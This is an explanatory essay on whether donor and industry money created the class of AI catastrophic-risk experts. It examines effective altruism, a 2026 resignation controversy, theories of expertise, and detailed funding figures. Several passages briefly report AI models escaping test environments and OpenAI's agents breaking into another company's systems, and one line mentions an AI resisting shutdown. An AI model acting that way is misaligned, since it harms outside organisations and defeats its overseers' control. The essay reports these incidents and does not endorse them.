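# Did philanthropic and industry money manufacture a class of AI risk experts?

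## What do critics mean when they say AI risk experts were manufactured?

Over the past decade, a small group of wealthy donors has paid for much of the research, training and advocacy on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). The largest is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some of the people these donors have supported now advise legislators, brief journalists and speak publicly as authorities on whether advanced AI could escape human control. Critics say the donors, with help from AI companies, manufactured these authorities. Defenders say the donors found able people who were already worried and funded their work.

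AI safety is research and policy work aimed at reducing severe harm from advanced AI. The gravest such harm is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the field's money and many of its people came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became more prominent through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. On this view, even a small chance of extinction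 can outweigh a great deal of present suffering, because extinction would prevent all future lives.

Effective altruism's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, damaged the movement's reputation when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and a court later convicted him of fraud. The movement has no leader. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years.

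### The dispute in autumn 2026

The dispute is several years old but reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

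Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Jacob Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, took this as proof that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts.

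Within a week the Trump administration responded, and much of its response was about the people who were worried. President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

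A memo then circulated in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network, and emphasizes that her husband once ran a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Most of the rest is about shrimp, veganism and abortion, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But "pipeline" is a real accusation that money produces alarmed experts.

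Others applied the idea to Coxon himself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has long argued against "doomers", his term for people who expect AI to end in disaster. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) pointed out that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken effective altruist money. According to the Capital Research Center's reading of foundation filings, Coxon also received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The scholarship programme did exist, but Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", since records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. In late October, Wang (2026) went further in a student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which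 alleged that a premeditated effort linked Coxon's resignation, the summer's security incidents and an open letter in which some 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the government to slow automated AI development.

The people under attack responded in different ways. Anthropic's leaders distanced themselves from effective altruism; Daniela Amodei had already said of the effective altruist label, "I don't identify with that terminology." Robinson took the scrutiny as a chance to explain ideas "just strange enough" that people misread them. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose essay on famine relief helped inspire the movement, called the attacks bad faith in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) and said that effective altruists had been right about AI for a long time.

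### Two ways of being an expert

Saying that someone manufactured an expert could mean two different things, because "expert" has two senses. Alvin Goldman (2018), a philosopher of knowledge, distinguishes objective from reputational expertise. He starts by defining an expert in a domain as someone who has more true beliefs, and fewer false ones, about it than most people do. This kind of expertise is objective, so someone who learned the history of opera alone at home can have it without a certificate or admirers. Reputational expertise means being treated as an expert by others, and a person can have plenty of it while knowing very little.

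The truth-based definition is too broad. *What do experts know* objects that an undergraduate who has passed one chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people but is not a chemist. One remedy is to require more knowledge, say at the 99.99th percentile. Goldman's own accounts include more than knowing truths. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) also requires skill in applying that knowledge to new questions, and his 2018 paper ends up describing experts by what they can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill.

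The ability to apply new knowledge to new questions is hard to judge in AI risk. Nobody can yet count anyone's true beliefs about whether AI will cause human extinction, because the answer isn't known. Outsiders can check related knowledge, such as how labs train models, how the models behave in tests and how past forecasts turned out. Coxon clearly has some of this knowledge. Goertzel, who thinks Coxon's politics came first, notes that Coxon won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says "the guy knows what he's doing". But expertise is always specialised, and someone skilled at pretraining may not be skilled at foreseeing what societies will do with the result. Some philosophers would go further and say that where equally informed people disagree widely, perhaps no one has the knowledge that expertise requires. That doubt applies to people who call the danger a hoax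 as much as to those who warn of extinction.

So the public relies on reputation more here than it does with, say, bridge engineering, and money can help build reputations. In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, Stephen Turner (2001), a philosopher of social science, asks how the authority of experts can be compatible with democracy. Part of his answer is that the public accepts or rejects claims to expertise, and rejects many. He sorts experts by who accepts them. P2P Foundation's *Experts* reproduces Tim Hayward's summary of the typology as Turner restated it in 2014. Nearly everyone in a society acknowledges doctors and physicists, satisfied readers acknowledge the author of a self-help book, and only members of a sect acknowledge its theologians. The type relevant here is experts who address the general public but draw their support from influential parties with an interest in the acceptance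 of their opinion.

Critics place AI risk experts in that subsidised category, which often describes their funding accurately. But Turner defines the category by where an expert's support comes from, not by how much the expert knows, so it includes a brilliant toxicologist on a foundation's payroll and an economist whose employer wants lighter regulation, as well as a hired propagandist. Some people now treated as AI risk experts might fit better with the theologians, because their authority began inside one community and then spread. A large part of the dispute is whether it spread through money or persuasion.

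### Four claims inside one charge

"Manufactured" covers at least four separate claims. Each requires different evidence, and any of them could be true of a given person while the others are false.

CREATION is the claim that these people would not be experts without the money. In the objective sense of "expert", this is hardly a criticism, since public research budgets create cancer experts every year by paying for their training, and nobody objects. It is a serious criticism only if the money conferred standing without knowledge. To support it, a critic would need to find people whose titles, platforms and invitations arrived with the grants, and who had no record before them and little demonstrable skill after. A comparison with applicants whom the donors narrowly turned down would be stronger evidence. If the rejected applicants mostly became recognised experts anyway, the money did not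 create the experts who received it. Coxon is a poor example of CREATION, because a Cambridge mathematician whom OpenAI and then Anthropic hired for technical work did not owe his abilities to a $20,000 scholarship, though the money may have helped him.

AMPLIFICATION is the claim that the voices already existed but money made them louder than their merits warrant. Critics can easily show that the voices are loud, but they also need a measure of merit that doesn't itself depend on prominence, such as forecasting records or the judgement of specialists outside the funded network (the people and organisations the main donors support, whether or not they coordinate). Then they have to rule out other causes of the loudness, such as readers' appetite for frightening stories. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the accusers and a researcher who studies how the media cover technology, devotes much of her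 Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, to readers' appetite. A *Guardian* journalist wrote in a since-deleted post that the paper's piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times the readership of its piece on best cases. If frightening stories attract readers on their own, some of the loudness would exist without any donor.

Members of the movement sometimes boast of their reach, and Weiss-Blatt collects examples. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence for AMPLIFICATION, because Habryka describes people who read something and found it convincing, and good arguments can convince people as well as bad ones.

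SELECTION is the claim that donors picked people for their conclusions. It doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If a funder hires only people who already think AI could be catastrophic, the resulting group will be nearly unanimous, and outsiders may mistake that agreement for a research finding. Evidence would include grant criteria that reward a conclusion, equally able sceptics who applied and were rejected, or researchers who lost support once they grew less worried. Selection can also happen innocently, because people who fear something tend to volunteer to work on it. Goertzel's account of Coxon describes SELECTION, mostly of this voluntary kind. Coxon "was an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher", he writes, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, had for years urged bright young people to take jobs inside the labs and change them from within.

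PURCHASE, the crudest and harshest claim, is that people changed their views, or professed views they do not hold, for pay. Supporting it would take evidence such as a sceptic who became alarmist on receiving a grant, or private messages that contradict public testimony. Coxon's case is again hard for the critics to explain. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. He might recover some of that money through a later career in advocacy, and he has told *TIME* that he hopes to do public communication about what the next few years of AI will bring, but the largest sum available to him was for staying. PURCHASE can also work in the opposite direction, since an engineer with valuable shares in an AI company has a reason to keep quiet about its dangers.

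Critics usually offer a chart of who funded whom as evidence, but it is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others. Wang, for instance, links the two nonprofits that gave organisational support to the lab employees' letter to effective altruism through an online forum account that one founder opened in 2015, past jobs, political donations and shared funders. These links show that the people knew one another and drew on the same pool of money. We would expect to see them whether a donor had recruited people to deliver a set message or like-minded people had found like-minded donors. Grants to the letter's organisers also could not explain the event that prompted it, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

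### Who makes the charge, and why

The accusers agree on little else. Early ones included scholars of AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. The most prominent is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. She and Émile Torres trace talk of existential risk to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and others. In their view, people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse share these ideological roots, and the money behind both groups draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe the wider complaint that worry about uncontrollable AI uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources. Those resources could go to addressing the market power of large technology firms, society's dependence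 on privately held infrastructure, or the policing of vulnerable groups with AI tools.

Critics mainly charge that money amplified certain views, so the strength of the charge depends on the merits of those views, which Bareis and his co-authors tried to assess. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including appeals to machine consciousness and speculative growth models. These findings count against the papers they read, but less clearly against the experts in dispute, because the review excluded the blogs, books and commentaries that Bareis and his colleagues themselves say dominate the debate. The search also came almost two years before the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave both sides more than speculation to argue about.

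Some critics on the political left object more to effective altruism's donors than to its ideas. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building the oligarchy they wanted.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto czar, argued in November 2025 that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires paid for a propaganda campaign. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his argument and its main source, Weiss-Blatt's map of several hundred organisations and their donors, whose giving she puts at more than $1 billion. Sacks also pointed to polls in which far more Chinese than American respondents expect AI to do more good than harm. But the two countries differ in many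 ways besides the spending of donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, and the polls cannot show which difference explains the gap. Sacks worries that regulation might slow American companies in a race with China, whereas Gebru objects that talk of far-off catastrophe leaves those same companies with too little scrutiny.

Weiss-Blatt's own position is more careful than Sacks's use of it. She calls the AI risk world "inflated" and "top down" rather than grassroots, which amounts to AMPLIFICATION with some CREATION. But she asks journalists only to "situate their warnings within the networks that produce them", rather than denounce every warning. That means asking who is warning, what framework shaped the warning and who funds the work. These questions are fair, but they would be fairer if she pressed them equally on people who say AI is safe. She treats the two groups differently because, she argues,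 optimists build things while doomsayers try to stop them.

### The defence

In reply to Sacks, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" for science and growth but also poses "unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The spokesperson added that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. The spokesperson denied that the organisation peddles doom and appealed to how widely its view is held, but did not address the charge that its money had helped to spread that view.

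A fuller defence has three parts, one of which is that these experts earned their standing on merit. Singer says effective altruists warned a decade ago, well before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable, that AI might not follow its makers' wishes, and he counts the hacking incidents of 2026 as vindication. The incidents do give him some support, since they show that people were right to say AI systems would behave in ways nobody asked for. But the record so far supports that warning better than the more drastic one about extinction.

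*Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices. Defenders answer that Washington had almost nobody else who understood the technology. If so, the money filled a gap in expertise. This partly weakens AMPLIFICATION but not SELECTION, because whoever funds the missing experts still gets to choose them.

The last strand is that AI companies, investors and other foundations also fund rival experts, who play down catastrophic risk or prefer to discuss other issues. The same question about funding applies to whoever promoted the attacks of September 2026. Rival funding doesn't refute the critics' charge, but it does matter to AMPLIFICATION, which is a claim about how much attention AI risk experts get relative to others. If their rivals are funded too, AI risk experts may get no more attention than they should.

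Defenders also doubt that the campaign Sacks describes had the effect he claims. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have not persuaded most people to share their concerns.

### What a funding trail can prove

Adelstein's most important point was that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". He is right, because whether an AI system would resist being switched off depends on the system, not on Moskovitz's wealth. Anyone who can follow an argument for the danger, or repeat the experiment behind it, can judge it without knowing who paid for it.

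Most people cannot judge most arguments on substance, so they rely on testimony, which means believing something partly because a knowledgeable person told them. Goldman's 2001 paper is about how a novice in this position can decide which of several experts to trust. The experts' funding is relevant to such a novice, and basic probability theory shows how much.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and then an expert warns of it. How much the warning should raise that estimate depends on how many times more likely the expert is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. If an independent expert would warn 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, the ratio is 4. The odds rise to 4 to 9, and the listener should now put the chance at about 31 per cent. If a donor has favoured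 people inclined to worry, the figures might instead be 90 and 60 per cent. The ratio is then 1.5, and the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent. If the expert would have warned whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

The listener's probability never falls below 10 per cent in this calculation. Proof that an expert was bought or hand-picked can remove a warning's value as evidence, but it cannot turn the warning into evidence of safety, so "they are funded, so it is a hoax" does not follow. The same arithmetic explains why SELECTION can do more damage than PURCHASE even though everyone involved is sincere. A second independent expert, as good as the first, would raise the listener's probability from 31 per cent to 64, but any number of further experts whom the donor chose for agreeing with the first would leave it at 31.

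How much to discount a warning also depends on facts about the person giving it, and these can point in opposite directions. Coxon spent years among effective altruists before he trained a large model. That makes it more likely that he would have sounded the alarm whatever he saw inside the labs, so his warning should persuade a listener less. But he also gave up shares, which makes it less likely that he would have spoken without believing what he said. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he said that Coxon was correct, so he had reasons to say nothing.

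## Who has paid for work on AI risk, and how much?

Experts' alarm about AI is weaker evidence if one donor picked all of the experts, so the amount of money and the number of donors both matter. The field spent about $3 million in 2015. Donors gave more than $500 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided more than half of the grant money in each of the last three years.

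All these totals are estimates. Donors publish some grants late and others never, several of them give money to one another, and nobody has settled which projects count as AI safety.

### From two institutes to a billion dollars a year

In 2014 two institutes did almost all the work on AI as an existential risk: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, and it turned to the dangers in 2005. Together the two institutes spent $1.75 million in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending across the field rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had an AI safety programme of some kind. These figures cover only groups that explicitly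 worked on risk from superintelligent machines and omit, for example, mainstream computer scientists who study how to verify software. The figures for company researchers are rough guesses that assume $300,000 per person.

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark had co-founded. The gift was about three times what the whole field spent that year. FLI grants then paid for most of the technical work at universities.

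Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015 too, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, built them into a programme from 2016. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* lists $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy among the early backing for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley. Campos and Schiff put the total for AI grants at about $330 million by 2023 in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese counted $336 million in the grant database, about 12 per cent of everything Open Philanthropy had given since 2017. Half the AI grants were for about $257,000 or less, but a few very large ones raised the average to $1.67 million.

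Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was briefly a major funder of AI safety. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million between February and August 2022. After FTX went bankrupt that November, recipients had to return many of the donations the fund had made after 11 August.

The published figures diverge after 2023. McAleese counts $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for 2024, while the organisation's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the figure at $168 million. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, since McAleese set out to count research on risks from advanced AI, while the larger figure also covers security and field-building, which is spending on training, jobs, conferences and institutions to enlarge a research field.

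There are three figures for 2025. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million, while its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, gets $409 million by adding a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks. Manifund, itself a small funder, points out that the database omits some of the largest recent grants.

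Funding jumped again in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI over the year and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its leaders think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and they want the field to be ready for a wave of new donors. They have also sped up grantmaking. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had $10 million approved for a new institute 12 days after a first conversation. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Commitments can take years to spend, however, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will draw its $68 million over three years.

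### Tallinn, Buterin and newer donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the field's steadiest other backer. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million, indirectly from him. Independent assessors recommend the grants, and Tallinn's priorities guide their recommendations but don't bind them. According to Manifund, the fund's annual totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Not all of this money went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 2025 grants by recipients' past work and put about $29.4 million of $34.2 million, or 86 per cent, under AI. The 2026 list includes $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project and more than $1 million for a foundation that wants to defeat ageing.

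In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF. He is paying $29 million, or 46 per cent, of the $63.1 million that the fund's assessors recommended in the main round. SFF and Coefficient Giving are therefore no longer fully independent sources of money, because Moskovitz funds both.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI a large holding of shiba inu, a joke cryptocurrency. He expected it to raise $10 million to $25 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). FLI sold its tokens for roughly $500 million and moved towards political advocacy. Very little of this money shows up as grants to others. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in all, the largest being $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. FLI can therefore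 look like one of the biggest funders or one of the smallest, depending on whether one counts the money it received or the money it passes on.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. Most of its AI spending goes to useful applications and to making AI more capable. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and at one point aimed for $200 million in 2026.

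The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic gave around $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law and AI among the nonprofit's past recipients. The Astralis Foundation, which also aims for about $100 million, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

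### What the AI companies pay for

AI companies have donated little to work on AI risk but employ many people to do it. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety research fund of a little over $10 million. Two months later OpenAI offered another $10 million to university groups, graduate students, nonprofits and independent researchers. On McAleese's figures, the two programmes supplied about $13 million in 2024, or 12 per cent of that year's grants. The Forum's fund named its last recipients in December 2025 and appears to be winding down.

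AI companies spend more on their own safety teams than they give away. McAleese estimated that running the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, as nonprofits would cost $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the number of safety researchers by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs, a rule of thumb he took from the tax returns of two nonprofits. The estimate predates the companies' recent growth and probably understates computing costs, but it is still more than twice what they gave away in 2024. Anthropic also pays trainees through its Fellows Program for AI safety research. Eric Rogstad, one of the two board members of the company that runs SFF's grant rounds, was due to join the programme in 2026.

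The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it was completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and computer security, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Manifund guesses that the year's total will be $250 million. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Nvidia has promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

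Direct grants from AI companies came too late and were too small to have manufactured most of the experts now in dispute. But companies also pay salaries, and a company that employs many of the field's researchers can influence what they study and what they feel free to say.

### How concentrated is the funding?

In 2015 the field was so small that a single donation from Musk dominated its funding. No one has published a full breakdown by donor for that year, so his exact share is unknown. McAleese lists grants by funder up to 2024, and Manifund does so for 2025 and 2026.

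| Year | Grants counted | Largest funder | Its share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $111 million | Open Philanthropy | 57% | 2.8 |
| 2025 | $566 million | Coefficient Giving | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | Coefficient Giving | 54% | 3.0 |

The last column shows a standard measure of concentration, which is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. Four funders who each gave a quarter of the money would score 4, and a single funder would score 1. The thirteen funders on the 2026 list score about 3, as would three funders who gave equal amounts.

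The sharp rise in 2025 may not be real, because the two lists use different definitions. Replacing McAleese's figures for Coefficient and SFF with their own broader totals raises Open Philanthropy's 2024 share to 69 per cent, close to its 2025 share. The fall in 2026 seems more likely to be real, since several new donors have arrived, but it depends on an estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, without which Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent. Counting company payrolls would lower every share, and counting Moskovitz's personal contributions to other funds would raise the latest one slightly.

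Even a count of three effective funders may overstate how many independent judgements lie behind the grants. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot offers to introduce its own grantees to Coefficient and Longview. The advisers to Schmidt Sciences' safety programme include Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025, and JueYan Zhang, who runs another safety fund. With these ties, an applicant whom one funder finds unconvincing can't count on an independent assessment from the next. The ties are not improper, and they are hard to avoid in a small field.

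### Weiss-Blatt's $2.9 billion

Weiss-Blatt's earlier estimate, which Sacks used, was more than $1 billion. It covered a circle of donors, and Fortune (2025) named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried among them. By October 2026 her total had grown to $2.879 billion. She attributes about $2.034 billion of it to Coefficient Giving, $486.2 million to FLI and related bodies, and the rest to three other funders ($216 million, $112.4 million and $30 million).

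The Coefficient figure includes more than $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit during 2026, which is 35 per cent of the grand total. Coefficient had committed some of this money by October, as the August commitments show, but a forecast for a year still in progress does not belong in a sum of past spending. Without the forecast, the total is about $1.88 billion.

The FLI figure has a different defect, because it includes transfers between related bodies. If a foundation moves $100 million to a sister organisation, which then grants $40 million to a third, adding up their payments gives $140 million, although only $100 million existed. The size of the overlap is unclear, so a range is safest. If all $486.2 million is genuine spending, 65 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's total is money that donors had already given. If none of it is, the share drops to 48 per cent, or about $1.39 billion.

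The $216 million matches the total SFF reports on its website for all the funding it has organised since 2019. If the figure comes from there, it includes grants for biosecurity and other causes, as well as Moskovitz's 2026 contribution.

Without the forecast, Weiss-Blatt's figure for Coefficient is about $1.03 billion. Adding McAleese's $336 million up to 2023 to Coefficient's own totals for 2024 and 2025 gives $855 million. The gap is small enough that a broader definition of AI work could explain it. Her headline therefore overstates past spending, but she is right that one grantmaker has put roughly a billion dollars into the field.

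### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, makes a much weaker case for a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The group adds $5.9 billion that donors have "deployed" to $37.8 billion that they have pledged, so 86 per cent of the total has not yet been given. Much of the pledged money would come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and it is far from certain that AI safety would receive most of it. Pledges like these also rise and fall with the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes the same dependence for the field's future funding in general.

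Much of Bull Moose's $5.9 billion also went to causes other than AI. The total includes $3.9 billion for every grant Coefficient Giving has made to any cause, including late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and campaigns for more housing and better conditions for farm animals. Over a decade, Coefficient committed roughly $1 billion to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, and in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) it promised as much again for a single year. If about $1.03 billion of its past grants went to AI, as Weiss-Blatt's count implies, then about $2.9 billion, or roughly half of Bull Moose's total, went to other causes.

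Buzzetti, the group's president, went further when he announced the findings in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*. He said effective altruist groups had spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes, which counts malaria vaccine trials as partisan spending. He also uses the figure 99.8 per cent for two different things. In the announcement, it is the share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and staff that went to Democrats. In the summary of the findings, it is the Democratic share of $611 million from the whole donor network.

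The *New York Post* then presented the $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers" had been spending a fortune. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called this "deceptive even for them", because the Bull Moose document is largely about the political spending of people connected to Anthropic. It adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. Those ties are a reason to check the figures, but the arithmetic behind the total is wrong regardless of who funded the document.

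### People, computers and campaigns

AI safety funding includes money for training researchers and money for renting computer chips, but only the first does much to produce experts. Donors do not publish how their funding divides between the two. The information they have published suggests that the early money went overwhelmingly to people.

Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field was so small at the start that his organisation mainly funded "talent pipelines" and young research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to people around a Stanford student initiative who wanted to run a summer school for software engineers as a side project. This became MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Its first group had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants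 and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Smaller funds also supported individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which got about 40 per cent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy, typically gave about $25,000, often so that someone could study or change careers.

Campos and Schiff note that early funders had to pick individuals and teams before the field had degrees, a settled curriculum or a record of proven success. Funders could not rely on universities to have certified people already, so their own judgement of who was promising mattered more than it would in, say, chemistry. This bears directly on SELECTION, the claim that donors chose people for their conclusions.

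More of the money now goes to research projects, which can be expensive to run. Coefficient Giving spent $46 million on technical safety research in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. This raised the technical share of its AI spending from 27 to 45 per cent, assuming that the technical and overall figures use the same categories. Salaries are only part of what a research grant pays for. In the tax returns McAleese used, wages made up about 62 per cent of spending at MIRI, where much of the work is theoretical, but only about 30 per cent at Redwood Research, which experiments on AI models. Coefficient is now encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets as well as higher salaries.

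Some of the money pays for persuasion. FLI funds online creators who make videos and other content about AI risk. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave about $1.5 million through SFF to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. These grants are relevant to AMPLIFICATION because they buy attention for a view, but they don't train anyone to understand AI.

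At least one large grant, $30 million from Open Philanthropy, went to OpenAI, a company that was building the technology. Some people in the field believe the grant sped up AI and so made the danger worse. Campos and Schiff report that others disagree, saying that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. On either view, it would be odd to count this grant as money for manufacturing people who warn about AI.

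Redwood, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, is the clearest case of an institution that donors created. It received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and grantmakers there have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but no other source of money on that scale is visible. It is harder to know whether Redwood's researchers would have become experts anyway. Some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, so without donor money the most able of them might have worked at a frontier lab.

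## How does a grant turn someone into a recognised expert?

Donors usually reach future experts years before legislators or journalists do. They fund a student group or an online course, then a few months of supervised research, then a salary at an institute where the person publishes and becomes known. By the time the person is invited to testify, advise or comment, they already have a title, a list of papers and colleagues who will vouch for them. Most professions work roughly like this. AI safety is unusual because the same few donors often pay at every stage, and because for a long time universities played little part in judging who was competent.

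### From a reading group to a salary

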